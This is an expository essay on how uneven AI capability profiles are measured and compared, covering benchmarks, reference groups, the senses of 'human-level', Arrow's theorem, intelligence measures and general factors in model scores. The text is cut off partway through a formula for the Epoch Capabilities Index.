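# Uneven Capability Profiles of AI Systems, Humans and Animals

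## What an uneven capability profile is

People, animals and AI systems are all good at some things and bad at others, but their patterns of strengths and weaknesses differ. Systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text and, often, images) can now do work that few people can, yet they still fail at some tasks most people find routine. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes an example of each. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest secondary-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points within the 4.5-hour time limit, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test built from 180 analog clock designs, the best model read about half the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your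 Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports later scores of 66.7% for the best model, as of September 2026, and 90.7% for people.

The pairing joins two systems, since the best clock reader in Stanford's comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, not Gemini Deep Think. But a single system can show the same split. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, a selective American mathematics contest, while the human comparison group averaged 6.24, according to Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. When ClockBench launched in 2025, the same model had the highest score of the AI models tested, which The Decoder reported as 13.3%.

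Unevenness of this kind raises three questions. Can capability be ordered on one scale, so that one system can be called more capable than another without specifying the task? Would an AI that matches people across many tasks still lack abilities that humans and animals have? If one party ends up weaker at most things, what are its remaining skills worth when it deals with the stronger one? People who argue about these questions often use "capability" and "human-level" in different senses without noticing, so this section defines those terms first.

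### Where the word "jagged" came from

The common word for an uneven profile is "jagged". In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored and credits Andrej Karpathy with making it popular. If a line is drawn through tasks that seem about equally hard to people, the frontier, meaning the limit of what AI can do, zigzags across it. Some of these tasks fall well inside the frontier and others fall outside it.

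*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 consulting tasks that the researchers judged to be inside the frontier of GPT-4's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than the control group. On another task, which the researchers had selected to be outside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

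GPT-4 is several generations old, and because the researchers deliberately chose the task it failed, the study gives no estimate of how much of a consultant's job the model couldn't do. It also measured people working with an AI, not the AI alone. Its lasting contribution is the finding, which Morris and colleagues take from it, that how difficult a task seemed to people did not predict whether the AI could take it over. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988, when he remarked that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation while low-level perception needed a great deal.

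### Capability

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions. Evaluators infer it from the system's performance because they can't observe it directly, and this inference can go wrong at several points.

One success is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 70% of the time, independently on each try. In three tries, it has a 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, chance of getting at least one right, and a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of getting all three right. Only the second figure is much use for judging whether to rely on the model. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether models can interpret scientific images, and ran each of its 161 tasks three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three runs right on 103 tasks, or 64%. Models with similar rates of solving a task at least once differed in how consistently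 they could do it again. Google DeepMind has built a similar benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, describes as a test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

Failures need the same care, since a person who misreads a clock once can still tell the time. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a visual reasoning test that the company built with Scale AI. One question shows a photograph of library shelving and asks whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Such a repeated error looks less like a slip, although three attempts at one photograph are little evidence of how the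 models handle bookshelves in general.

A benchmark score measures capability even less directly, because it also depends on the test settings. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of two-dimensional puzzle games, scored by how efficiently the player acts compared with people. With the official test software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI then switched on two settings, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses a long history, and the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in the higher score, but both scores can be correct for the conditions in which they were measured, which is why the definition of capability includes the conditions.

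Scores can also mislead because of problems with the tests. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%, and warns that test questions sometimes appear in training data, which inflates models' results. Even when a test is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from a score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* divides the inference into two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured, and from there to whatever people actually care about. For clocks, the first step goes from a percentage on ClockBench to skill at reading clock faces, and the second might go from that skill to reading instruments in general. Either inference can be wrong. The essay adds that a score of zero seldom implies complete incapability, and that a score of 100% does not imply mastery.

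Capability also differs from the physical means of exercising it, such as hands or sensors. A pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model directed real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, in a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a new AI response each time. The same model then succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, in a median time of 4 minutes. Ten attempts with each setup is a small sample, but the drop in time is large. The article also covers a test in which nine models took turns controlling a simulated humanoid robot, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. It is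 hard to tell from that result alone how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to the robot's three-fingered hands or the software connecting them to the models.

A claim about capability has to specify the system, which may be the bare model, the model with a search engine and a calculator, or the model with a robot body. Morris and colleagues also distinguish between measuring a model and measuring the larger system around it. The same applies to people, because a person has a different profile with a calculator than without one.

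Skill is harder to separate from means when people acquire it by working with their hands, because that experience may matter even for tasks that do not require hands. Toner gives the example of a senior laboratory scientist who could advise a younger colleague over a video call. The advice is purely cognitive work in the sense that the scientist can give it remotely, but it draws on 40 or 50 years of tinkering with equipment. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience would do it well.

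### Profiles and reference groups

A capability profile lists a system's levels across a chosen set of abilities or tasks, and the choice of set affects what the profile can show. Morris and colleagues compare three ways of choosing it. The first is a list of cognitive abilities taken from psychology, with perhaps ten to twenty broad headings such as memory and reasoning. It is short enough to read, but it may leave out skills that people do not have. The second is a list of practical skills, which is closer to what users want to know but can become unmanageable. One American catalogue has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third is a list of the tasks for which people use AI, which changes as the economy changes.

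Whether a profile is uneven depends on the reference group, the population whose performance sets the zero point and unit of comparison. Morris and colleagues propose setting the human average on each task to zero and the human standard deviation to one, so a model that scores +2 is two standard deviations above the group's average. They use groups because individual people are uneven too. A group also has strengths and weaknesses, and a model that shares them counts as smooth. Their jaggedness index, which summarizes the profile in a single number, rises only as the model's pattern departs from the human one.

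A capability profile is uneven only relative to a reference group. A system that scores 95% on nine tests and 20% on a tenth looks uneven, but its scores depend on how hard the test writers made the questions. With harder questions in the first nine tests and easier ones in the tenth, the same system could score 60% on all ten. Saying that the original tests were equally hard requires naming a group that finds them equally hard.

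In Elorian's test, which of two kinds of question GPT-6 Astra handles better depends on whether its scores are compared with people's. Astra scored 58.2% on questions about what happened before a scene or will happen next, and 55.6% on questions about the patterns and rules that a scene implies, so its raw score was slightly higher on time. People scored 97.0% and 89.2%, so Astra trailed them by 38.8 points on time and 33.6 on patterns and rules. Relative to people, it did better on patterns and rules. The differences are small and neither ranking is secure.

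Many bats hunt in the dark by biosonar: they emit high-pitched calls and locate insects from the echoes. Suppose bats were the reference group, and the tasks came from a bat's life, such as catching a moth at night, telling by echo how far away it is, and finding the way back to a roost. Humans would do tolerably well at finding the way back and fail at the rest. (Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues, but nobody catches moths that way.) Compared with bats, humans would have an uneven capability profile, with a severe weakness in tasks that every healthy bat can do.

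The bat standard fails in the other direction. No bat does algebra, so every bat scores zero and the spread among bats is also zero. We therefore can't divide by that spread to measure how far above bats a human stands. Morris and colleagues run into the same problem with humans as the reference group. A task that no human can do would make their measure infinite, and one of their remedies is to cap the result at a fixed number of standard deviations. A human standard is therefore poor at measuring abilities that people lack, such as biosonar.

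Unevenness is still real. If a company needs a machine to read gauges and it can't, the company has a problem, whichever population the machine is compared with. The choice of reference group only affects whether the failure counts as surprising.

### Four meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" names a reference group and a standard within it, both at once, and writers use it for at least four different things.

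Human-level performance can mean the level of the average person. This is the natural meaning for a task like reading clocks, and Morris and colleagues offer a representative sample of adults as one of their two main baselines. The sample may be small, though. According to Illingworth, the human score at ClockBench's launch came from five people.

It can also mean the level of an expert in each field, which is the other main baseline that Morris and colleagues discuss. Stanford HAI uses an expert standard for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The human validators scored 81.2%, and AI accuracy reached 93% in 2025. No living person meets this standard in every field, so a system that did would have broader expertise than anyone.

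A stricter use of "human level" means matching the best human at each task. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions that combine text with images, Stanford HAI sets the "human" line at 88.6%, the best expert's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% in February 2026, just below human level by this standard, though very probably far above an average adult. The two tests appear in the same chapter, but their "human" lines represent different standards.

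Finally, the phrase can refer to what humanity achieves collectively through firms, laboratories and states, with a division of labour, written records and decades of time. An exam taken by one candidate cannot measure this. A system might beat the best individual at every separate task and still be unable to build an airliner, which takes thousands of people working at the same time and catching one another's mistakes. Conversely, many well-coordinated copies of an expert-level system might match a large organisation even if no single copy surpassed the best human at anything.

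Averaging complicates all four. A system might score two units above the human average on half of its tasks and two units below on the other half. Its mean would equal the human average, yet hardly any person has a profile like it. Morris and colleagues describe this as a difference between "human-level" and "human-like". They also quote OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify which humans, and because it covers only "most" work, a system could meet it while people remain better at the rest.

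## When different abilities can be put in one order

A system may beat people at most tasks and lose to them at the rest. More testing can't by itself settle whether such a system is more capable than people, because someone has to decide how to weigh the wins against the losses.

### Dominance

No such decision is needed when system A dominates system B, meaning that A is at least as good at every task on the list and better at one or more. B is then never the better choice, whatever mixture of those tasks a person cares about. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its human comparison groups do not dominate each other, since the model did better on the AIME but worse on clock faces.

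Dominance gives only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. With a long list of tasks, it leaves nearly all pairs unranked. Suppose two systems have unrelated profiles, so that each task is an independent coin toss between them, with no ties. Each system wins all n tasks with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2^(1−n). That is 1/2 for two tasks, 1/4 for three and 1/512 (about 0.2%) for ten. Among twenty such systems compared on ten tasks, more than 19 on average would not be dominated by any other.

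A system that does well on one test tends to do well on others, which makes dominance more common than if scores were unrelated. But dominance still becomes less likely as tasks are added. Suppose A has a 90% chance of beating B on each task, independently. Most people would readily call A the more capable system, yet it wins all of ten tasks only 35% of the time, and all of fifty tasks about 0.5% of the time.

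The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. A model may lead on reading instruments in general but trail on clocks with Roman numerals. Splitting a task into parts can remove dominance in this way, but it can't create dominance that was absent from the averages over those parts.

Philosophers have found the same problem in ordinary language. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several underlying dimensions. They point out that if "healthier" required being at least as healthy in every respect, there would be "rampant incompleteness", with many pairs of people left unranked. They doubt that everyday comparisons fail so often, which suggests that people use more than dominance to make them.

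### What weights add

To rank every pair, an evaluator has to decide how much a lead on one task counts against a lead on another, usually by giving each task a weight. Suppose A scores 80 on translation and 30 on reading instruments, while B scores 60 on both. With equal weights, B leads 60 to 55. If translation has weight w, A's total is 80w + 30(1 − w), which exceeds B's 60 when w is above 0.6. The scores don't determine whether translation should get 50% of the weight or 70%.

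A dominates B exactly when every set of positive weights puts A ahead, because if A trails on even one task, an evaluator can put B ahead by giving that task nearly all the weight. This test includes absurd weightings, and excluding them lets evaluators rank more pairs. For example, if everyone with a stake in the comparison would give translation between 30% and 50% of the weight, B is ahead for all of them, even though they disagree about the exact figure.

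On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account of comparative words, "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true when every acceptable method of combining the dimensions of health supports it, and vague when acceptable methods disagree. They imagine a series of Suzys, each with slightly better cardiovascular health than the one before and all with somewhat weaker muscles and joints than Bill. The first Suzy is clearly not as healthy as Bill and the last clearly is, but there is no sharp point where this changes. "More capable" is plausibly vague in the same way, with many clear cases and a blurred region between them.

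A plain average gives the most influence to the tasks on which scores differ most, so using one doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights. Suppose system A scores 90 on a set of yes-or-no questions and 60 on another test, while system B scores 60 and 80. A leads on average, 75 to 70. If someone replaces half of the yes-or-no answer key with coin tosses, every system gets about 50% on that half, so A's score falls from 90 to 70 and B's from 60 to 55. A is still ahead on that test, but by 15 points instead of 30, and B now leads on average, 67.5 to 65.

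*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) used random labels of this kind to test how stable benchmark rankings are. These labels do not change which model is better at a task, but they reordered the leading models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard that ranks by average score.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, while multiplying the scores penalizes an uneven profile. A system with scores of 9 and 1 beats a system with two 4s on the sum, 10 to 8, but loses on the product, 9 to 16. Which method is right depends on how the work combines the skills. A nurse who reads a gauge and then calculates a dose needs both skills, because good arithmetic can't correct a misread gauge. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes statistical models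 from educational testing that make this choice explicit. In some, a question requires every skill on a list, and in others any one of the skills is enough.

### Majority comparison and Arrow's theorem

Someone who distrusts weights might instead rank one system above another if it scores higher on more tasks. This method uses only the order of the scores within each task, so their spread no longer matters. But it may not produce an order at all, as these invented scores show.

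| System | Translation | Clock reading | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose three AI systems are tested on translation, planning and clock reading. System A beats B on translation and planning, B beats C on translation and clock reading, and C beats A on clock reading and planning. Each wins one comparison by two tasks to one, so counting wins doesn't put the systems in one order. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same circular pattern in elections in 1785. If the ranking on each task were random, the pattern would occur in 1 of 18 cases on average.

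Circles occur in real results too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on accuracy, response time and length of output, and counted one model as beating another if it did better on at least two of the three. On questions in formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 because it was more accurate and its output was shorter. Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers also searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found circles in 51 of 57 subjects.

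The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty goes beyond majority counting. Consider any rule that takes rankings from two or more tasks and combines them into one overall ranking of three or more systems. Arrow's theorem states that no such rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of task rankings and always returns a complete ranking without circles.
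- If one system is ahead on every task, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two, whichever other systems are present.
- No single task settles every comparison regardless of the others.

Many leaderboards avoid circles by ranking models on win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. But win rate violates the condition about other systems, as Zhang and Hardt show with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie for the lead with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. Suppose a fourth model is added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on six. Model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. (The paper gives model 1's total as 17, apparently a slip, but the order is the same either way.) Model 2 now leads,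 although neither model has changed and each task still ranks the two of them as before.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use order alone. Zhang and Hardt note that it does not apply to an average, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The theorem also does not predict how often circles will occur. It shows that no rule can handle every possible combination of rankings, but a given set of tests may never produce the combinations that cause problems.

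Gordienko and colleagues checked how often majority comparison works in practice. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. It always worked with three measures of accuracy, and it worked in about 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, which suggests that circles are mostly a danger when the measures conflict. On OpenML, a different collection of datasets, it produced a full ranking for only 40 of 80.

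A person who is very strong in one ability is rarely very weak in another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning would be unusual, so a rule for ranking people's intelligence might not need to cover such a case. They add that impossibility results still hold under several weaker versions of the requirement to cover every case. Leaving out unusual combinations is much harder to justify when comparing people with AI systems, because AI systems often have combinations of abilities that would be bizarre in a person.

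Zhang and Hardt also examined whether existing benchmarks could be both broad and stable. They compared eighteen benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the models' ranking varied from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the benchmark's overall ranking. An evaluator can get perfect stability by repeating one task many times, but only by giving up breadth. The link between variation and instability is a pattern in these benchmarks, not a theorem like Arrow's.

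D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the best ways around Arrow's theorem are to accept an incomplete ranking or to use more information than the order on each dimension. If equal steps on each dimension mean equal amounts, and steps on different dimensions can be compared, then a weighted sum satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights satisfy them, so the conditions don't determine which weights to use.

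Some dimensions have meaningful distances, while others have only an order. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that plausible conditions for combining dimensions also conflict when the two kinds are mixed. They argue that the conflict depends on too strict a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view leaves many ways of combining such dimensions.

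### Two general definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007, in *Universal Intelligence*, that tries to fix the weights by a general principle. In words, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote it, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

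Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs 10 bits has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of one that needs 20.

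The measure gives each agent a single number, so it can rank any two agents. But the weights depend on the programming language, or more formally on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Program lengths on any two reference machines differ by at most a fixed constant, because each machine can simulate the other. The constant hardly matters for long programs, but it has a large effect on Υ because most of the weight falls on short programs, and a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

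In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. For any agent whose behaviour a program can compute, even one that repeats a single action forever, there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. An agent that is optimal under one machine can also score close to the minimum under another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

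They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and gives nothing to an agent that departs from it. The coin-toss calculation also suggested that dominance cannot rank agents when every possible task is included.

The damaging machines are contrived, and anyone who settles on a sensible machine gets a definite order. But that order depends on the choice of machine, just as it depended before on the choice of weights, and there is no agreed test for which machine is the natural one. K also cannot be computed in general, so any practical version of the measure has to approximate it.

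Dhar and colleagues drop the simplicity weights and propose evaluating a model's generality, which they define as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This distribution still weights the tasks, because more frequent tasks count for more. They recognise that two systems can have the same average even if one fails at trivial tasks and the other fails only at the hardest, so they propose examining how success declines as tasks become more difficult. This requires an order of difficulty that holds for every system in the comparison, and the study of consultants using GPT-4 gives reason to doubt that people and language models share one.

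François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

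value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's intelligence score is the average of the contributions from each task in a chosen scope. A task's difficulty of generalising is how far it goes beyond what the system's earlier experience prepared it for. If two systems reach the same skill on a task with the same difficulty for both, but one needs 10 units of knowledge and experience and the other needs 1,000, the task contributes 100 times as much to the first system's score.

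Two systems with identical profiles may differ greatly in how they would handle a task outside the list, and Chollet's definition captures this difference, which current scores miss. It still requires weights, because someone has to choose which tasks to include and how much each skill counts. Chollet deliberately chose a human-centred scope, since he held that generality makes sense only relative to some range of tasks. His formula also measures a rate of learning, not capability, and a slow learner with many skills can be more capable than a quick learner with few. Applying the formula to a commercial language model would require measuring everything in its training data, which outsiders seldom know in detail.

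### Order without distance

Even when everyone agrees that one system is better than another, they may not be able to say how much better. Whether they can depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero and supports comparisons of both differences and ratios.

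Suppose three models answer 50%, 80% and 90% of a test's questions correctly. In percentage points, the gap between the weakest and middle models (30) is three times the gap between the middle and strongest (10). In odds, or correct answers per wrong answer, the models score 1, 4 and 9, so the gap between the middle and strongest models is now the larger one (5 against 3). Both scales put the models in the same order, but the test results do not show on which scale equal gaps represent equal differences in capability.

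*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a score can support claims about order even if it is only loosely linked to the ability behind it. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, as long as test scores and ability rise together. Inferring that the first person is 50% better would require a link close to a law of nature. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or stalling also depend on the size of differences, so they need a vertical axis on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

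Measuring ability in familiar units such as minutes does not show how much more capable one system is than another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Minutes have a true zero and equal steps. The essay gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, as 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

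The essay calls this implausible and suggests, as an explanation, that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case capability would be closer to the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the step between the versions is about 1.3 doublings, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. It concedes that this intuition could be wrong and that the example favours its argument. If METR's standard is 80% success instead of 50%, the step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. That still seems a lot for one version change, but the argument rests on a judgement of plausibility, and the data fit either scale.

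Winning odds have a similar limitation. In chess, they can give a true ratio scale of a player's strength at winning. But the best engines never lose to people, partly because they avoid the clear mistakes that people make, so by this measure they would be infinitely better players. Combined indexes are limited too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, fits one number per model to results from many benchmarks, and the spacing between those numbers depends on the curve that its designers assume.

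Early thermometers had a milder version of this problem, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists eventually solved it with a theory of temperature. The essay leaves open whether there will ever be such a theory for capability. For now, people can do slightly better than putting things in order, because they can also rank some of the gaps between them. In the essay's example, the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although nobody has a unit of democracy.

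Without an interval scale, the order can also depend on how scores are expressed once an evaluator combines several tasks. Suppose A scores 90% and 50% on two tests, and B scores 75% on both. B has the higher average, 75 to 70. If the scores are converted to odds, A has 9 and 1 and B has 3 and 3, so A has the higher average, 5 to 3. Both calculations use the same answers and equal weights. Averaging therefore avoids Arrow's theorem only by relying on distances between scores, which the evaluator has to assume when measuring capability.

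### An index for a stated purpose

People can still rank systems sensibly when they know what the ranking is for. Jo and Wilson give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Because the program is meant to detect the disease, an evaluator should count missed cases and false alarms instead.

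A purpose can supply both the weights and the units. For example, suppose a factory processes 1,000 invoices and reads 50 gauges a day, and a wrong invoice costs £2 to correct while a misread gauge costs £40. System A gets 1% of invoices and 50% of gauges wrong, and system B gets 3% and 10% wrong. A's mistakes cost £1,020 a day (£20 + £1,000) and B's cost £260 (£60 + £200). B is better for this factory, and since money has a true zero, the manager can also say that B's mistakes cost about a quarter as much. An office with the same invoices and no gauges should prefer A, at £20 a day against £60, so the right order depends on the buyer. The y-axis essay similarly accepts that some scales serve particular purposes better, and it considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress.

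The same approach works for a wider audience if the index leaves the weights open. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes methods for ranking systems by their users' preferences, so each user can get a different order from the same results. Often a buyer doesn't need a complete order. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a system that beats every other one or, failing that, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Forty of the OpenML datasets, or half, gave no full ranking, but 21 of these still had a clear winner and another 18 gave a shortlist. The buyer can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most for the job.

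Developers can tailor their systems to a published index. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tasks as voters and describes training a model on a benchmark's own datasets as manipulating the vote. The manager who tests systems on the factory's own invoices and gauges, without publishing them, gives developers much less opportunity to do this.

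## Why AI models' test scores rise together

Different tests don't rank AI models in exactly the same order, but their rankings agree far more than those of tests of unrelated skills would. If the rankings were identical, any set of positive weights would give the same overall ranking. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions too. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and researchers now apply the psychologists' statistical methods to AI models. These methods measure how strong the pattern is, but they can't show by themselves what causes it.

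### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two test-takers are picked at random, the one who scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other 50% of the time if the correlation is 0, 67% if it is 0.5 and 77% if it is 0.75. These percentages assume that the scores follow bell curves.

A battery of tests has a positive manifold when scores on every pair of tests correlate positively. Charles Spearman observed this in people in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained it. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

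Principal component analysis condenses such a battery into fewer numbers. The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Ten tests therefore have a total variance of 10. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest variance. The squared weights must add up to 1, so that larger weights can't inflate the variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by the number of tests is the share of the total variance it accounts for. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first.

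With two tests that correlate at 0.5, the first component weights both equally and has a variance of 1.5 out of 2, a share of 75%. The second component is the difference between the two tests and has the other 25%. If the tests had no correlation at all, each component would have 50%, so a share of 50% can mean that there is nothing in common. More generally, if K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is:

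r + (1 − r)/K

When r is 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 62.5% for four and 54% for twelve. A short battery therefore looks more one-dimensional than a long one, even if its tests are no more strongly correlated.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. A component summarises all the variance, including the noise and peculiarities of each test, while a factor is meant to capture only what the tests share. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of a positive manifold. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac, and researchers have also reported one in dogs and orangutans. Analysts usually decide how many components or factors to keep by running a parallel analysis, which generates random data of the same size and keeps only the components that are larger than the random ones.

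### General factors in AI models

Ilić and Gignac started from 3,862 language models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so they cut the sample to 591 fairly distinct models. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the correlations between test scores were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Two larger samples, with looser rules about near-copies, gave similar results.

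The figure is higher than in people, perhaps partly because of the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so luck and fatigue weakened the measured correlations less than they do in human testing. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with nothing on vision, short-term memory or speed. The researchers had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

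Later studies of newer models have found similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in another collection of results, although two smaller components were also larger than random data would produce.

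Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how models ranked on each pair. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common. Models from 2025 also outscore models from 2019 on almost any test, so, as Epoch AI warns, benchmarks that cover many years of models will correlate more strongly.

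Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the organisation's wider set of benchmarks and found a weaker first component, which explained about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on it, and the weights were fairly even. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they did well at office tasks and operating a computer but badly at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Greg Burnham, who wrote the essay, recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

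Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models, most with some scores missing, and grouped the models by period. For each period, he calculated the first component of the scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
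|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

One interpretation of the figures is that the link between test scores strengthened and then weakened. On this account, every laboratory in 2023 used the same method, building larger models and training them on more data, so all abilities improved together. Later their methods diverged, as some developers trained models to reason at length before answering and others concentrated on code or tool use.

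### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same tests and old tests become too easy for new models. The index instead relies on an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Its formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

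score = σ(α(C − D))

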